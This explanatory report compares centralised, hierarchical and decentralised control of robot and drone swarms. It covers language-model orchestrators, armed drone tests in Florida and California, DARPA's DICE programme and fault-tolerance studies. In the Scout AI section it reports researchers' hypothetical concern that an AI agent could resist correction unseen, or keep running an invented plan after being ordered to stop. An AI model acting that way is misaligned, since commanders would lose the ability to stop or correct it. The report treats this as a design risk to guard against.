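Robots that learn at the same time make learning harder for one another, because an action that worked earlier may fail once the neighbouring robots change their behaviour. It is also hard to tell from a group score which robot's actions helped. A common solution is to train the robots together but let them act separately. During training, usually in a simulator, an extra network called a critic receives what every robot senses and does, and estimates how well the group will perform. Those estimates guide the changes to each robot's policy. Each policy receives only the inputs its robot will have in the field, so engineers can remove the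 critic after training and load the policies onto the robots.

The group therefore has a central view only during training. This gives it some of the coordination of a joint plan without a link to a planner. But the critic is not available during deployment to help adjust the policies if the site differs from the simulator, and policies trained for six robots may not work well for a group of sixty.

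Robots trained together can share one policy or use several different ones. With a shared policy, every robot's experience improves the same parameters. An hour of simulation with 20 robots provides 20 hours of experience for one shared policy, or one hour each for 20 separate policies. Engineers also have only one policy to test and update, and a spare robot can take any place in the group. But robots in the same situation do the same thing. Two drones equally far from an unsurveyed field may both fly to it, or both leave it to the other. Giving the policy each robot's number or role as an extra input can break the tie, but any flaw in the parameters still affects every robot.

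Separate policies let a drone with a thermal camera and a ground vehicle with an arm each learn what suits its equipment, and a flaw in one policy need not affect the rest. But each policy learns from less experience, and engineers have more policies to test. Robots may also come to rely on their partners' behaviour. If one drone always searches the left bank of a river because its partner always searches the right, a replacement partner that also searches the left will leave the right bank unsearched.

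Some designs get varied behaviour without giving each robot its own policy. Li and colleagues describe earlier work by Just and colleagues in which each foraging robot switched among several evolved search strategies based on what it sensed. That swarm did better than uniform swarms across different layouts of objects. The result is evidence for having robots behave differently from one another, but it does not show that they need different models.

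### A language model for each robot

In the foraging system that Li and colleagues built, each robot queries its language model only after delivering an item, after returning empty-handed, and after searching for 60 seconds without success. At the first two points, the model chooses among going back to where the robot last found something, following a trail that another robot has shared, and searching at random. An older program drives the robot, and it also makes the choice if the model's answer arrives late or is not on the list of permitted actions.

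The language models exchange no messages, so the robots coordinate only through the shared trails. A poor answer usually wastes one trip. A model stored on the robot works without a radio link, but a robot that queries a model on a remote computer loses access to it when the link fails. The fallback lets the robot keep foraging in either case.

Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026), in *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, gave each of three simulated robots a different language model. The robots repeated the same trip to a goal 30 times. Between trips, each robot's language model revised a short policy of five numbers, such as the largest turn allowed, and four preferred actions. During a trip, a small network on each robot learned from experience and chose every move, so no robot had to wait for a language model while driving.

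This is a multi-model design with local control, but the robots are not fully independent. After each trip, all three language models read a shared board showing each robot's policy and results, and they sometimes receive advice to copy useful parts of the best policy. This can spread successful ideas, including ones that work only on this route. Two of the three models also belong to the same family, Meta's Llama. The complete system reached the goal on every trip, but the study examined how to combine language models with local learning and did not test whether three different models do better than three copies of one.

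### The live test in Florida

On 13 January 2026, one person directed three armed drones against three separate targets at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. The main account comes from Auterion (2026), which makes the drones' software. The company says the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software navigated, managed the formation, kept the drones clear of one another, and controlled the final approach.

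If the operator approved each target, a human was in the loop and the drones were not acting as autonomous weapons. Auterion does not say whether the operator gave three approvals or one for the whole group. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site that reported on a Pentagon video of the test, describes the operator as a mission commander who gave general orders. It reports that the coordination software runs as an app on each drone, and that the drones communicate and organise the attack by set priorities. It also says, without giving a source, that each drone would continue its task after losing contact with the operator. If that is correct, a person who had authorised an attack could not call it off once the link failed.

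Several other claims about the test rely on Auterion's own account. The company calls it the first of its kind by any company using small, expendable drones. Janes, the defence publisher, attributes even the basic result, three targets destroyed, to Auterion, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* also attributes its description of the test to the company. Auterion writes that service members observed the test, but Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* says they conducted it. None of these accounts gives a failure rate or describes how the drones performed when a link or a drone was lost, so the test is weak evidence that distributed control is robust.

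They also do not reveal whether the drones carried copies of one trained model, but all of the drones used the same coordination software. An Auterion representative told Janes in April 2026 that thousands of planned drones of two designs would be able to run the software.

### DARPA's plan for teams without a centre

Through its DICE programme, DARPA wants to find out whether large teams of AI agents can work without a central orchestrator, which its call for proposals describes as a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Each agent would have an adaptor, software that coordinates with other agents and keeps its own agent to its assigned role. The agents could come from different suppliers and use different models.

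*Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (Jha, 2026), a briefing by the programme's manager, gives provisional targets of 500 agents in the first phase, 5,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. In the first phase, the team should recover when 20% of agents fail. In the second, 20% may be Byzantine, behaving in arbitrary or deliberately misleading ways, and in the third the share rises to 33%. That is close to the theoretical limit, because exact agreement using unsigned messages is impossible once a third of the participants can lie.

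The teams must also recover with fewer messages as they grow. For *n* agents, the allowance is proportional to *n*² in the first phase, *n* log *n* in the second and *n* in the third. Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 agents could use 10 billion messages under the first allowance, about 1.7 million under the second and 100,000 under the third. The third allowance is one message per agent, far too few for each agent to check with every other. Jha acknowledges that decentralised coordination has so far scaled only to a limited extent, even on simple tasks such as sharing out resources.

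In the first phase, a separate team will build a centrally orchestrated system, and the decentralised teams will compete against it on the same simulated missions. Much of the work on swarms lacks such a direct comparison. DARPA expects central orchestration to remain better for some tasks with well-defined steps. Work is due to start around February 2027, so there are no results yet.

Even good results would apply only partly to robots. DARPA says on its *DICE* programme page that the work will not include developing or deploying autonomous systems in the real world. The simulations need not reproduce physics in detail, and one simulated drone may contain several agents, for example one for navigation and another for perception. The evaluators will instruct some agents to act as if they had failed or turned against the team. This tests whether the other agents can recover, but it does not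 measure how often agents that share a model or an adaptor would go wrong together.

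## A planning model above smaller models

Some parts of the Pentagon are paying companies to build an orchestrator, while DARPA is looking for teams of agents that don't need one. In the usual design, a large model plans for the whole group, and smaller models or conventional controllers on the machines carry out their parts of the plan. This gives the group a joint plan without making it depend on a distant computer for every movement. But a person's instructions go through several translations before a motor turns, and each one can change their meaning.

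### From a sentence to a motor command

Suppose a flood coordinator has six drones and one ground vehicle and tells the orchestrator, "Photograph the road bridges below the dam before dark, and keep clear of the hospital."

At this point the orchestrator has only the words of the order. The coordinator may mean the three bridges that can carry lorries, while the map shows five. "Clear" could mean 50 metres or 500. If the coordinator speaks the order, the software may also transcribe it incorrectly. A simple check is to mark the chosen bridges and the no-fly area on a map for the coordinator to correct before planning starts.

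The orchestrator then writes a plan that gives each machine its tasks, route and limits. The software has to fill in whatever the person left out. *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone system in which a language model sorts every order into tracking, searching or staying in place. Any order that is neither tracking nor searching is treated as staying in place, and the drones form a grid if the user names no formation. These are sensible defaults, but the user did not choose them. An ordinary program can check that every bridge on the list has a drone, that the batteries will last and that no route crosses the no-fly area, but it cannot check whether the list contains the bridges the coordinator meant.

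Next, the coordinator reads the plan and approves it. People usually approve a summary, such as a map with a list of tasks, so they can miss an error in the details. The approval also rests on what everyone knew at the time. If a drone later finds a bridge under water, the orchestrator will revise the plan, so someone must decide beforehand which revisions need a new approval. A revision that sends drones over a new district might need one, while swapping two drones might not. The software can store the approved version and stop the group when a revision exceeds the agreed limits.

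Each machine then receives its own task, often in ordinary language: "Photograph the supports of the second bridge from upstream." The model on the drone uses this instruction and the camera images to choose where to fly. It might count the bridges from the wrong end, so the drone can send back the coordinates of the bridge it has picked for a program to compare with the plan. If the model never received the original request, it also can't take into account that an engineer needs the photographs to judge whether lorries can cross.

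Finally, the drone's model passes a position, height and speed to the flight controller, which calculates how fast each motor should turn. Numbers in a fixed format leave less room for interpretation, but they can still be wrong. For example, a height of 40 metres above sea level is underground if the drone is over a 60-metre hill. The flight controller can reject values outside set limits and correct the drone's course many times a second, but if the model gives it the position of the wrong bridge, it will fly the drone there.

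Reports lose detail on the way back up to the orchestrator. A drone that has photographed the wrong bridge may report "second bridge done", and the orchestrator will mark the task complete. The mistake will go unnoticed unless something compares the photograph or its coordinates with the map.

Small error rates add up along the chain. If four translations in a row are each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). Errors near the top also affect more machines. An orchestrator that places the hospital on the wrong bank misdirects all six drones, while a drone that misreads its task wastes only its own flight.

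### Scout AI's demonstration

On 18 February 2026, Scout AI (2026), a US defence start-up, released a video of a layered system destroying a target in central California. A commander gave an objective to the company's orchestrator, Fury, which directed a ground vehicle and several drones. According to the company, Fury wrote a plan, sent it to the commander for approval, and then gave each machine its task in natural language. It reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in a structured text format that the vehicle's existing software accepts, so the flight controllers need no changes. During the mission, Fury combined video and position data and adjusted the plan.

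Jacobs reports the model sizes in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion on the ground vehicle and the drones. The smaller models gave their own commands to the driving and flight software. Memory is one practical reason for this split. At two bytes per parameter, the large model needs at least 200 gigabytes and a small one needs about 20, though compression can reduce the small model to about 5 gigabytes.

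Fury uses several models, but the errors of its large and small models may not be independent. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes the software as one proprietary family of models, and related models may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. The small models may also be copies of one another, but none of these accounts makes this clear.

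The company and the press describe the person's part differently:

| Stage | Scout AI's account | Jacobs' account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | The commander approved Fury's plan. | Someone entered a command phrase. The article mentions no approval. |
| Finding the target | One drone identified the target vehicle, and Fury redirected the others. | The system located the target, a truck, autonomously. |
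| The strike | Fury arranged the follow-on actions autonomously. | One drone received "computational clearance" to detonate its charge. |
| The person's role meanwhile | A human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision". | The strike ran "without real-time human intervention". |

Both accounts can be true, since a commander could have approved the plan, watched the mission and never intervened. But whether a human was in the loop depends on whether a person had to approve the strike itself. If the approved plan specified a particular truck, the commander had selected the target and the drone only had to recognise it. If the plan gave a general description, the drone selected the truck that matched. Unless the commander then confirmed that choice, the commander was at most on the loop, and the system worked as an autonomous weapon. Neither account mentions a confirmation, or whether the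 commander could have stopped the drone in its last seconds.

Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that Scout AI's engineers store spoken notes from field tests and match them by time to the video and vehicle data. If approvals were in the same record, it would show exactly what the commander had approved before the drone struck.

The commander also needs a dependable way to change an order. Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) argue that an AI agent, unlike a drone following fixed waypoints, can misinterpret an instruction, and that it may resist correction in ways its supervisors cannot see. An article in New Atlas raises the concern that such a system could invent a plan and keep carrying it out while its commander orders it to stop. Both concerns are hypothetical, and neither describes a fault in the demonstration. They still give a designer reason to send a stop order straight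 to the flight controllers, because the orchestrator or a smaller model could misread an order that passes through both.

A video of one successful mission does not show how often the system fails. Jacobs reports that the company expected Fury to need at least another year of development before it was ready for deployment.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon had opened a competition for this kind of software a month earlier. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for adopting commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) offers up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet, regardless of who made the vehicles. Companies had until 25 January to apply. The competition runs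 in "sprints" of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails one is eliminated. The Decoder describes five phases over six months, starting with software and ending with real-world tests.

The sample commands leave different amounts for the software to decide. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes one that arranges five craft in a formation, which a program can check by measuring their positions. Another tells the machines to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The line is a place on a map, but a person or a model must decide at the time what counts as a threat. NextGen Defense reports that the swarms must also work within clear constraints set by the operator. A limit on location is much easier to enforce than one that depends on a model recognising a threat.

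The top layer may contain more than one model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that two of the competing companies would use OpenAI's technology only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. Other software would have to plan and coordinate the mission.

The guidance quoted by Breaking Defense requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent links, and the orchestrator may eventually have to run without access to remote computers. It must also show operators which links are working and what the machines are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". On a map, a drone's last reported position can look the same as a live one, and an operator may send a stop order without realising that the drone never received it. Operators could spot both problems if the display showed the age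 of each report and whether each machine had acknowledged its latest order.

In DIU's announcement, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set the more demanding aim that the human should always understand what the system is doing and why. This aim cannot be met when a drone is out of contact, because the operator can know what the drone had permission to do, and perhaps predict what it will do, but cannot know what it is doing now.

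The day after the launch, the Pentagon released a video of a related experiment, in which one leader drone directed three others against three mock tanks. Breaking Defense reports that the narrator credits the leader drone with identifying what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told the outlet that a human operator had designated the targets. The two accounts differ on which layer chose the targets. The article dates the experiment to 8 January, five days before the Florida test, but the two may be the same event.

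On 19 November the Pentagon announced progress on the programme but no results. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge is complete, although the six months originally planned for it would have ended in the summer. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live for whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different kinds of vehicle. Neither report gives figures on how often an orchestrator misread an order.

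### Hierarchies that robots build themselves

If a group of robots loses its orchestrator, each robot still has its last task, but nothing can revise the joint plan. The robots could replace the orchestrator by forming a new upper layer among themselves. In *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this using only communication between nearby robots.

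Every robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one. When two robots from different groups meet, they compare their groups' quality scores, which are random unless the designer defines them. The robot from the lower-scoring group becomes the other's "child" and brings along any robots beneath it. As groups merge, they form a tree with a single brain at the top. Children send sensor information up the tree, and parents send movement instructions down. A child still balances those instructions against immediate needs, such as avoiding an obstacle. If it loses its parent, it becomes the brain of its own branch.

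The robots can also use the score to make decisions. In one mission they had to choose between openings in a wall. Any robot that had information about both sides of an opening split from its parent and set its score according to the opening's width. The swarm then reorganised around the robot that had first found the widest opening, so the choice of leader also determined the route. In a search-and-rescue mission, the brain detected that a robot was missing and sent another to split off and look for it. The rescuer lowered its score so that the main group would take it back when it returned.

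The robots completed every mission. Zhu and colleagues tested each mission in at least five trials with eight real ground and flying robots, and in 50 simulated trials with up to 65 robots. They also gave each of 65 simulated robots about a one-in-three or two-in-three chance of failing, depending on the trial. The survivors reorganised and continued in every trial, even after losing their brain. After all communication failed for 30 seconds, the group re-formed and left behind no more than three robots.

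Swarm size was a clearer limit. In simulations where the robots only had to form one group, swarms of up to 125 always succeeded. About 5% of trials ran out of time with 125 to 220 robots, and about 20% did with 220 to 250.

A new leader also cannot replace missing equipment. The ground robots depended on the flying robots' cameras, so when a flying robot failed, some of the ground robots beneath it lost contact with the group. Every robot also ran the same program, so replacing the leader did not remove any flaws in that program.

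### Switching between a central plan and a swarm

Zhou and Hunt have their robots start under a central planner and swarm only when necessary. They group the reasons for leaving the central plan into three kinds: a shortage of resources the planner needs, such as computing power or bandwidth; a threat to the planner or its links, such as false commands; and a loss of contact with the planner or the human operator.

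The switching rule compares two costs for each part of the site. *J*C is the cost of staying under the central planner, including a penalty for the current difficulties. *J*D is the cost of local coordination, including the later work of bringing the robots' records back into line with the planner's. With safety margins *h*₁ and *h*₂, the robots switch as follows:

- From central to local control when *J*C > *J*D + *h*₁.
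- From local back to central control when *J*D > *J*C + *h*₂.

Suppose the robots in one corner of a warehouse would need the equivalent of 40 minutes under local control, and both margins are 5 minutes. They leave the central plan when they would need more than 45 minutes under it, and return when they would need less than 35. Between those values, they stay in their current mode. Without the margins, they could switch repeatedly if the central plan's figure fluctuated around 40.

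The planner decides when to release the robots from its control, because it still has the overall picture. If it was only overloaded, it can also call them back. But if the robots are out of range or detect possible tampering with the planner, they have to decide on their own when to return to its control. They might check for a working link and then agree among themselves. If contact breaks suddenly, the planner cannot deliver the order to switch, so each robot also needs its own trigger, such as a time limit since the last message.

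Zhou and Hunt tested the rule in a simulation with an optimal central planner, a faster but less exact one, and local control. As the number of robots grew, the group stopped using the optimal planner once it finished fewer than 80% of its batches of tasks in time, and the faster planner once it finished fewer than half. The switching was stable, but the simulation drew planning times and costs from distributions based on earlier benchmarks and did not model robots moving during a switch.

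That transition may be the most dangerous moment. Zhou and Hunt warn that when some robots have switched and others have not, neither the central plan's guarantees nor the swarm's usual behaviour can be relied on. One robot might enter an aisle that the plan reserved for it just as another enters the same aisle under a local right-of-way rule. A human supervisor would have to track which robots were in which mode.

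Central orders can also hide how alike the robots are. Twenty copies of one model behave differently while a planner gives them different tasks, but they may all react the same way once the planner stops giving orders. Zhou and Hunt propose giving the robots different built-in tendencies that take effect only then.

### Verified control beneath a learned model

The instructions a group's models give can still be unsafe after the group is reorganised. Engineers can rarely prove what a large learned model will do in every situation, but they can prove a good deal about a short program that makes a robot brake and hover. Runtime assurance therefore backs up a learned controller with a simple, verified one. The learned controller normally drives the robot, while a simple monitor checks the robot's position, speed and other measurable quantities many times a second. If the robot is about to leave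 the set limits, the monitor hands control to the backup.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the violation. Take a survey drone with a top speed *v*, a monitor that needs up to τ seconds to react, and brakes that slow the drone at a rate *a*. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *v*τ + *v*² / (2*a*)

For a drone flying at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance *d* is 1 + 10 = 11 metres. If the drone's position may be wrong by 3 metres, the backup must take over at least 14 metres from the edge of the hospital's no-fly area. Strong wind would require a larger margin.

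The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If satellite positioning is off by 50 metres, both the learned controller and the monitor may get the drone's position wrong, which is a common-cause failure. The backup must also suit the machine, since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and hover. In a swarm, a drone that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind unless the others allow for it. The monitor can enforce only limits it can measure. For example, it can keep a drone away from the hospital, but it cannot check whether the drone is photographing the right bridge.

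In *UAVGENT*, conventional controllers drive the drones continuously and a language model adjusts their goals. The language model turns a person's order into a planned position for each drone. At regular intervals, it compares the drones' actual positions with the order and corrects the plan if they no longer match. Between these checks, each drone measures where its neighbours are and moves to reduce the difference from the planned spacing.

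Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the error that can remain between two checks. Let *E*(0) be the combined error in the drones' relative positions just after a check, and *E*(*t*) the error *t* seconds later. Then

*E*(*t*) ≤ *e*^(−λ*t*) *E*(0) + (*w* / λ)(1 − *e*^(−λ*t*))

Here *w* is the largest combined effect of disturbances such as wind and of movement in the planned positions. The value of λ depends on which drones can sense one another, and a higher value means the group corrects errors faster. If *E*(0) is 10 metres, λ is 0.5 per second and *w* is 1 metre per second, the error after four seconds is at most 3.1 metres. The first term fades with time, but the second approaches *w*/λ, which is 2 metres in this example, so the bound never falls below that.

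The proof assumes that the drones keep the same neighbours between checks, that disturbances stay within a known limit and that the planned formation is possible. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a case that breaks these assumptions. Twenty-four drones were following three cars as one group when the cars drove off in different directions. The local controllers quickly divided the drones by distance to the cars, which kept them on their targets but left uneven groups in distorted formations. At later checks, the slower language model brought the drones back to what the person had ordered by evening out the groups and restoring the formations.

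The proof covers how closely the drones follow the plan, but not whether the plan is what the person wanted. A formation can stay within its error limit while circling the wrong place. To guarantee that the drones also stay near the intended positions, Zhang and colleagues must assume, without proof, that the language model's error stays below some bound.

In their search-and-rescue simulations, the language model sent drones to different points in a forest and gave each a new point when it found nothing. When one drone detected the missing person, the model gathered all the drones around that person. In one scenario, an automatic correction also enlarged the search area. This is useful if the person has wandered outside the original boundary, but a boundary that the planning model can move does not restrain that model. A boundary meant to keep drones out of the path of a hospital's helicopters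 therefore belongs in the monitor on each drone, where the planning model cannot change it.

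## How the designs cope with failed robots, lost links and new conditions

Most of the trials described so far tested only one design, so they can't show whether a swarm copes with trouble better than a central planner would on the same job. A few studies have tested several designs on the same task, and their results fit poorly with the usual rule that central control is efficient and dispersed control is robust.

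### One floor, five kinds of control

Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, simulated small ground robots that had to visit every part of a square arena, 4 metres on each side and scattered with obstacles. They tried five kinds of control, listed here from the least central to the most:

- On a random walk, each robot drives straight until it meets a wall and then turns in a random direction. The robots never communicate.
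- With beacons, the robots move in the same way, but a hovering drone sends robots away whenever it sees more than a quarter of the group below it.
- In the hybrid formation, drones arrange themselves in a hierarchy, using the system that Zhu and colleagues built, and lead the ground robots back and forth in a line.
- In the central formation, a single drone that sees the whole arena leads the same line.
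- With predetermined lanes, a planner divides the arena before the start, and one drone keeps each robot to its own lane.

The team divided the arena into 256 cells and measured completeness, the share of cells that at least one robot visited, and the time a sweep took. They also measured how evenly the robots spread their time:

ρ = −√( Σᵢ |*v*ᵢ − *M*| / *c* )

Here *v*ᵢ is the total time that robots spent in cell *i*, *M* is the median of those times and *c* is the number of cells visited. A value of zero means perfectly even coverage, and more negative values mean less even coverage. Each setting had 50 trials. In the failure tests, two, four or six of the eight ground robots stopped at step 400 and stayed where they were.

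| Control | Covered, none failed | Two failed | Four failed | Six failed | Steps, none failed | Steps, four failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 94% | 91% | 82% | 61% | 7,624 | 9,275 |
| Beacons | 92% | 89% | 80% | 54% | 7,612 | 8,901 |
| Hybrid formation | 100% | 81% | 62% | 42% | 4,101 | 4,101 |
| Central formation | 100% | 81% | 62% | 42% | 4,101 | 4,101 |
| Predetermined lanes | 100% | 79% | 59% | 38% | 3,392 | 3,360 |

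With every robot working, the formations and the lanes covered the whole floor in about half the time the wandering robots took to cover 92 to 94% of it. Once robots failed, the wanderers covered more in the end, but they also ran for two to three times as long. When Jamshidpey and colleagues compared coverage at the same moment, the lanes and the central formation did as well as the wanderers or better, though the hybrid formation sometimes fell behind. After six failures, all five designs had covered about the same amount. The formations and lanes also spread their time more evenly in every condition. With six robots gone, the evenness measure ρ was −16.2 for the lanes and −19.9 for the random walk.

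The robustness measure that Milner and colleagues proposed gives a different impression because it compares each group with its own earlier performance. With four of the eight robots lost, the random walk scores 0.38 and the lanes score 0.09. Both count as robust, but the random walk seems far better. It loses little when a robot stops because that robot would have spent much of its time revisiting floor that others had already covered.

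The lanes did badly because no other robot took over the failed robots' work. A robot that stops at step 400 has finished about 12% of its lane. If no other robot enters that lane, losing four robots out of eight leaves 56% of the floor covered, close to the 59% in the simulation. A planner that detected the failures could have divided the floor again among the working robots. Four robots working in lanes from the start covered everything in 6,643 steps, so four survivors given new lanes at step 400 might have finished soon after step 7,000, allowing some time to reach their new positions and get around the stalled robots. The random walk had covered only 82% of the floor when it stopped, on average at step 9,275. Jamshidpey and colleagues expected replanning to help substantially but did not test it.

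Adding robots raised the random walk's coverage from 82% with four robots to 98% with sixteen. The three other designs with a formation or lanes covered all or nearly all of the arena at every group size, so they could improve only in speed and evenness. With sixteen robots instead of four, the central formation finished 4.6 times as fast and the random walk only 1.8 times as fast. But the arena stayed the same size, so sixteen robots were four times as crowded, and crowding hinders wandering robots more than robots in a line. Dispersed control might have looked better if the arena had grown with the group. Sixteen robots are also too few to overload one supervisor, though Jamshidpey and colleagues suggest that 500 might.

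Two other features of the study favoured central control. First, only ground robots failed, and no trial cut a radio link. Losing the supervising drone would have left the central formation without a leader but would not have affected the random walk. Second, the central designs had much better information, because their supervisor could see every ground robot, while the robots on the random walk could not even work out their own positions. A dispersed group that divided the floor by auction would have been a stronger rival, as would a network of robots that park themselves as temporary beacons and guide the others. Stirling and colleagues used such a network to cover 99.7% of their test environments in 2010.

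*Reducing Uncertainty in Collective Perception Using Self-Organizing Hierarchy* (Jamshidpey, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2023) compared four ways for robots to sample their surroundings and agree on an estimate. In one, the robots formed a hierarchy and combined their readings at a single point. The other three were fully decentralised. The hierarchy was generally faster, more accurate and more consistent, and it tolerated faults about as well as the others. When conditions varied from place to place, all four methods performed about equally. As in the sweeping task, bringing information together helped in normal operation, and keeping it dispersed gave no clear advantage when robots failed.

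### Why a half-broken robot can do more harm than a dead one

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) wrote that researchers often claimed swarms were robust by nature but rarely tested the claim. They also found that "robust" could mean at least five things, including that the robots are simple and therefore reliable, that the swarm tolerates noisy surroundings, and that it tolerates the loss of some robots.

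They applied failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method in which the analyst lists every part that could fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. Their example was a swarm that finds a target and surrounds it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. The robots have no map and stay together by radio. Each one regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. If a robot loses contact with another, and too few of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with that robot, it treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns back. A robot that senses the target turns back after any lost contact. This difference in behaviour draws the swarm towards the target.

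A robot whose radio fails drops out of this network and wanders off. The others treat it as a moving obstacle, and the swarm continues. A robot that can no longer sense the target barely affects the swarm's movement, which comes from the difference between two large parts of the swarm. A robot with broken collision sensors might hit an obstacle or the target, but its neighbours will steer around it. A robot that loses all power stops transmitting, so nothing keeps the others near it.

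A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works is a more serious problem. It stands still but keeps signalling, and neighbours that move away lose contact with it and turn back, so one stationary robot can hold the whole group in place. Winfield and Nembrini rated this fault as potentially serious even when it affects only one robot or a few, although in some of their simulations the swarm's attraction to its target was strong enough to overcome the effect. The fault does no damage when the swarm only has to stay together and not travel.

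Total failure is easier to tolerate than motor failure alone because the other robots stop taking the failed robot into account. A robot that could detect its own motor failure might make the fault harmless by switching off its radio or marking its messages as coming from a broken robot. But it would need a reliable way to detect the fault, and switching off the radio would also stop it from passing on messages that the group might need. In simulated warehouse trials by Milner and colleagues, a robot that kept hold of the next item on the list similarly delayed deliveries more than an absent robot would have.

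Winfield and Nembrini list the lack of a "common-mode failure point" in a fully distributed system among the reasons for calling swarms robust. That is true of the hardware if the robots share no equipment. But their identical robots all ran the same control program, so any mistake in its rule for turning back would have been present in every robot. Winfield and Nembrini recognised design errors as a separate problem and analysed only random faults in individual robots. Their analysis is therefore of little use for assessing a swarm in which every robot carries a copy of one trained model, because the most worrying fault may be in the model.

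### Whether larger swarms are safer

If failed robots do no harm, the chance that enough of them survive is simple to calculate. Suppose each of *N* robots keeps working through the mission with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the job needs at least *k* of them. The chance of success is

*P* = Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* robots are the working ones.

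If a survey needs eight robots and starts with ten, each with a 90% chance of lasting the day, it succeeds 93% of the time. The chance that all ten last is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. The chance that exactly nine last is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.387, and the chance that exactly eight last is 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.194. These add up to 0.930. With a hundred robots and a job that needs eighty, the chance of success rises above 99.9%, because the share of robots that fail is less likely to be far from 10% in a larger group.

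The result changes if failed robots get in the way. Suppose each robot has a 2% chance of losing its motors while its radio keeps working, and a swarm of any size can drag one such robot along but not two. The chance of having at most one is 98% in a swarm of ten but only 40% in a swarm of a hundred. If the number of failed robots a swarm could drag grew in proportion to its size, the larger swarm would again be safer. The outcome therefore depends on how the robots interact, not just on how many there are.

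Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), studied how a swarm's size affects its reliability, using a model and trials in which they made robots fail on purpose. With the worst kind of partial failure, the reliability of the whole swarm fell quickly as the swarm grew. A few broken robots can hold back such a swarm, and a larger swarm has more robots that can break. They concluded that large swarms will need new methods of tolerating faults.

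The formula also assumes that the robots fail independently. If a flaw in their shared model stops all of them on 1% of missions, even the swarm of a hundred succeeds at most 99% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to central designs, which supports Vásárhelyi's reply that they can have redundancy too. If the ten survey robots depend on one supervising drone with a 95% chance of lasting the day, the chance of success falls from 93% to 88%. With two spares, there are three drones, only one of which needs to survive. The chance of that is 1 − 0.05³, or 99.99%, so the chance of success returns to 93%. This assumes that the spares take over without trouble and do not share the first drone's faults. Still, three supervisors may be easier to keep working than a hundred robots when a failed robot can anchor the others.

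This undermines most of the claim that swarms are robust by nature. Under dispersed control, no single computer's loss stops the whole group, but whether the group tolerates broken robots depends on what those robots do to their neighbours. A designer has to establish whether it does separately for each fault and task.

### Language-model teams when the job changes

The sweeping robots followed fixed rules for a fixed task. Language models are supposed to help when the task changes, and Yu and colleagues compared two systems that use them under several kinds of change. *COHERENT* is a central planner. In DynaHMRC, each robot chooses its own actions, but an elected leader proposes the division of labour and updates it after regular group discussions, so the system is less decentralised than the sweeping robots.

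Simulated teams with two to four types of robot packed objects, sorted coloured blocks and made sandwiches. Partway through some tasks, the goal changed, a robot could no longer enter an area, an extra robot joined, or a robot vanished without warning. Both systems used GPT-4o, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether it matters where decisions are made. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the team compositions.

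| What changed during the task | Central planner | Each robot plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 82% |
| The goal | 51% | 83% |
| A robot lost access to an area | 68% | 85% |
| A robot joined | 64% | 77% |
| A robot dropped out | 56% | 60% |

Local planning did better in every row, but its lead was smallest when a robot dropped out, which is where its supporters would expect it to help most. In one of the four team compositions tested, a team of four that lost its drone, the central planner did better, 52% to 41%. Yu and colleagues list a failure that may explain this. Robots often kept to their original assignments and waited for a teammate when they could have done the work themselves, so they may keep waiting for a teammate that has dropped out.

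The central planner typically had trouble keeping track of progress. In the case described earlier, in which it mistook toothpaste for a required item and left every robot idle, it eventually noticed that the fork was missing. At step 27 it told a fixed robot arm to pick up the fork, and the arm replied that it had no record of one nearby. The planner then sent the other robots to search, with two steps left. Robots under central direction also revisited places about twice as often, an average of 7.7 times per task compared with 3.6.

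Some of the advantage may come from extra computation. DynaHMRC used about 1.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, because every robot made its own calls and took part in discussions. Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage to how the system organises that work, but they did not test a central planner that was allowed as many tokens. Such a planner could have used the extra tokens for a second call to compare its record with the list of required items.

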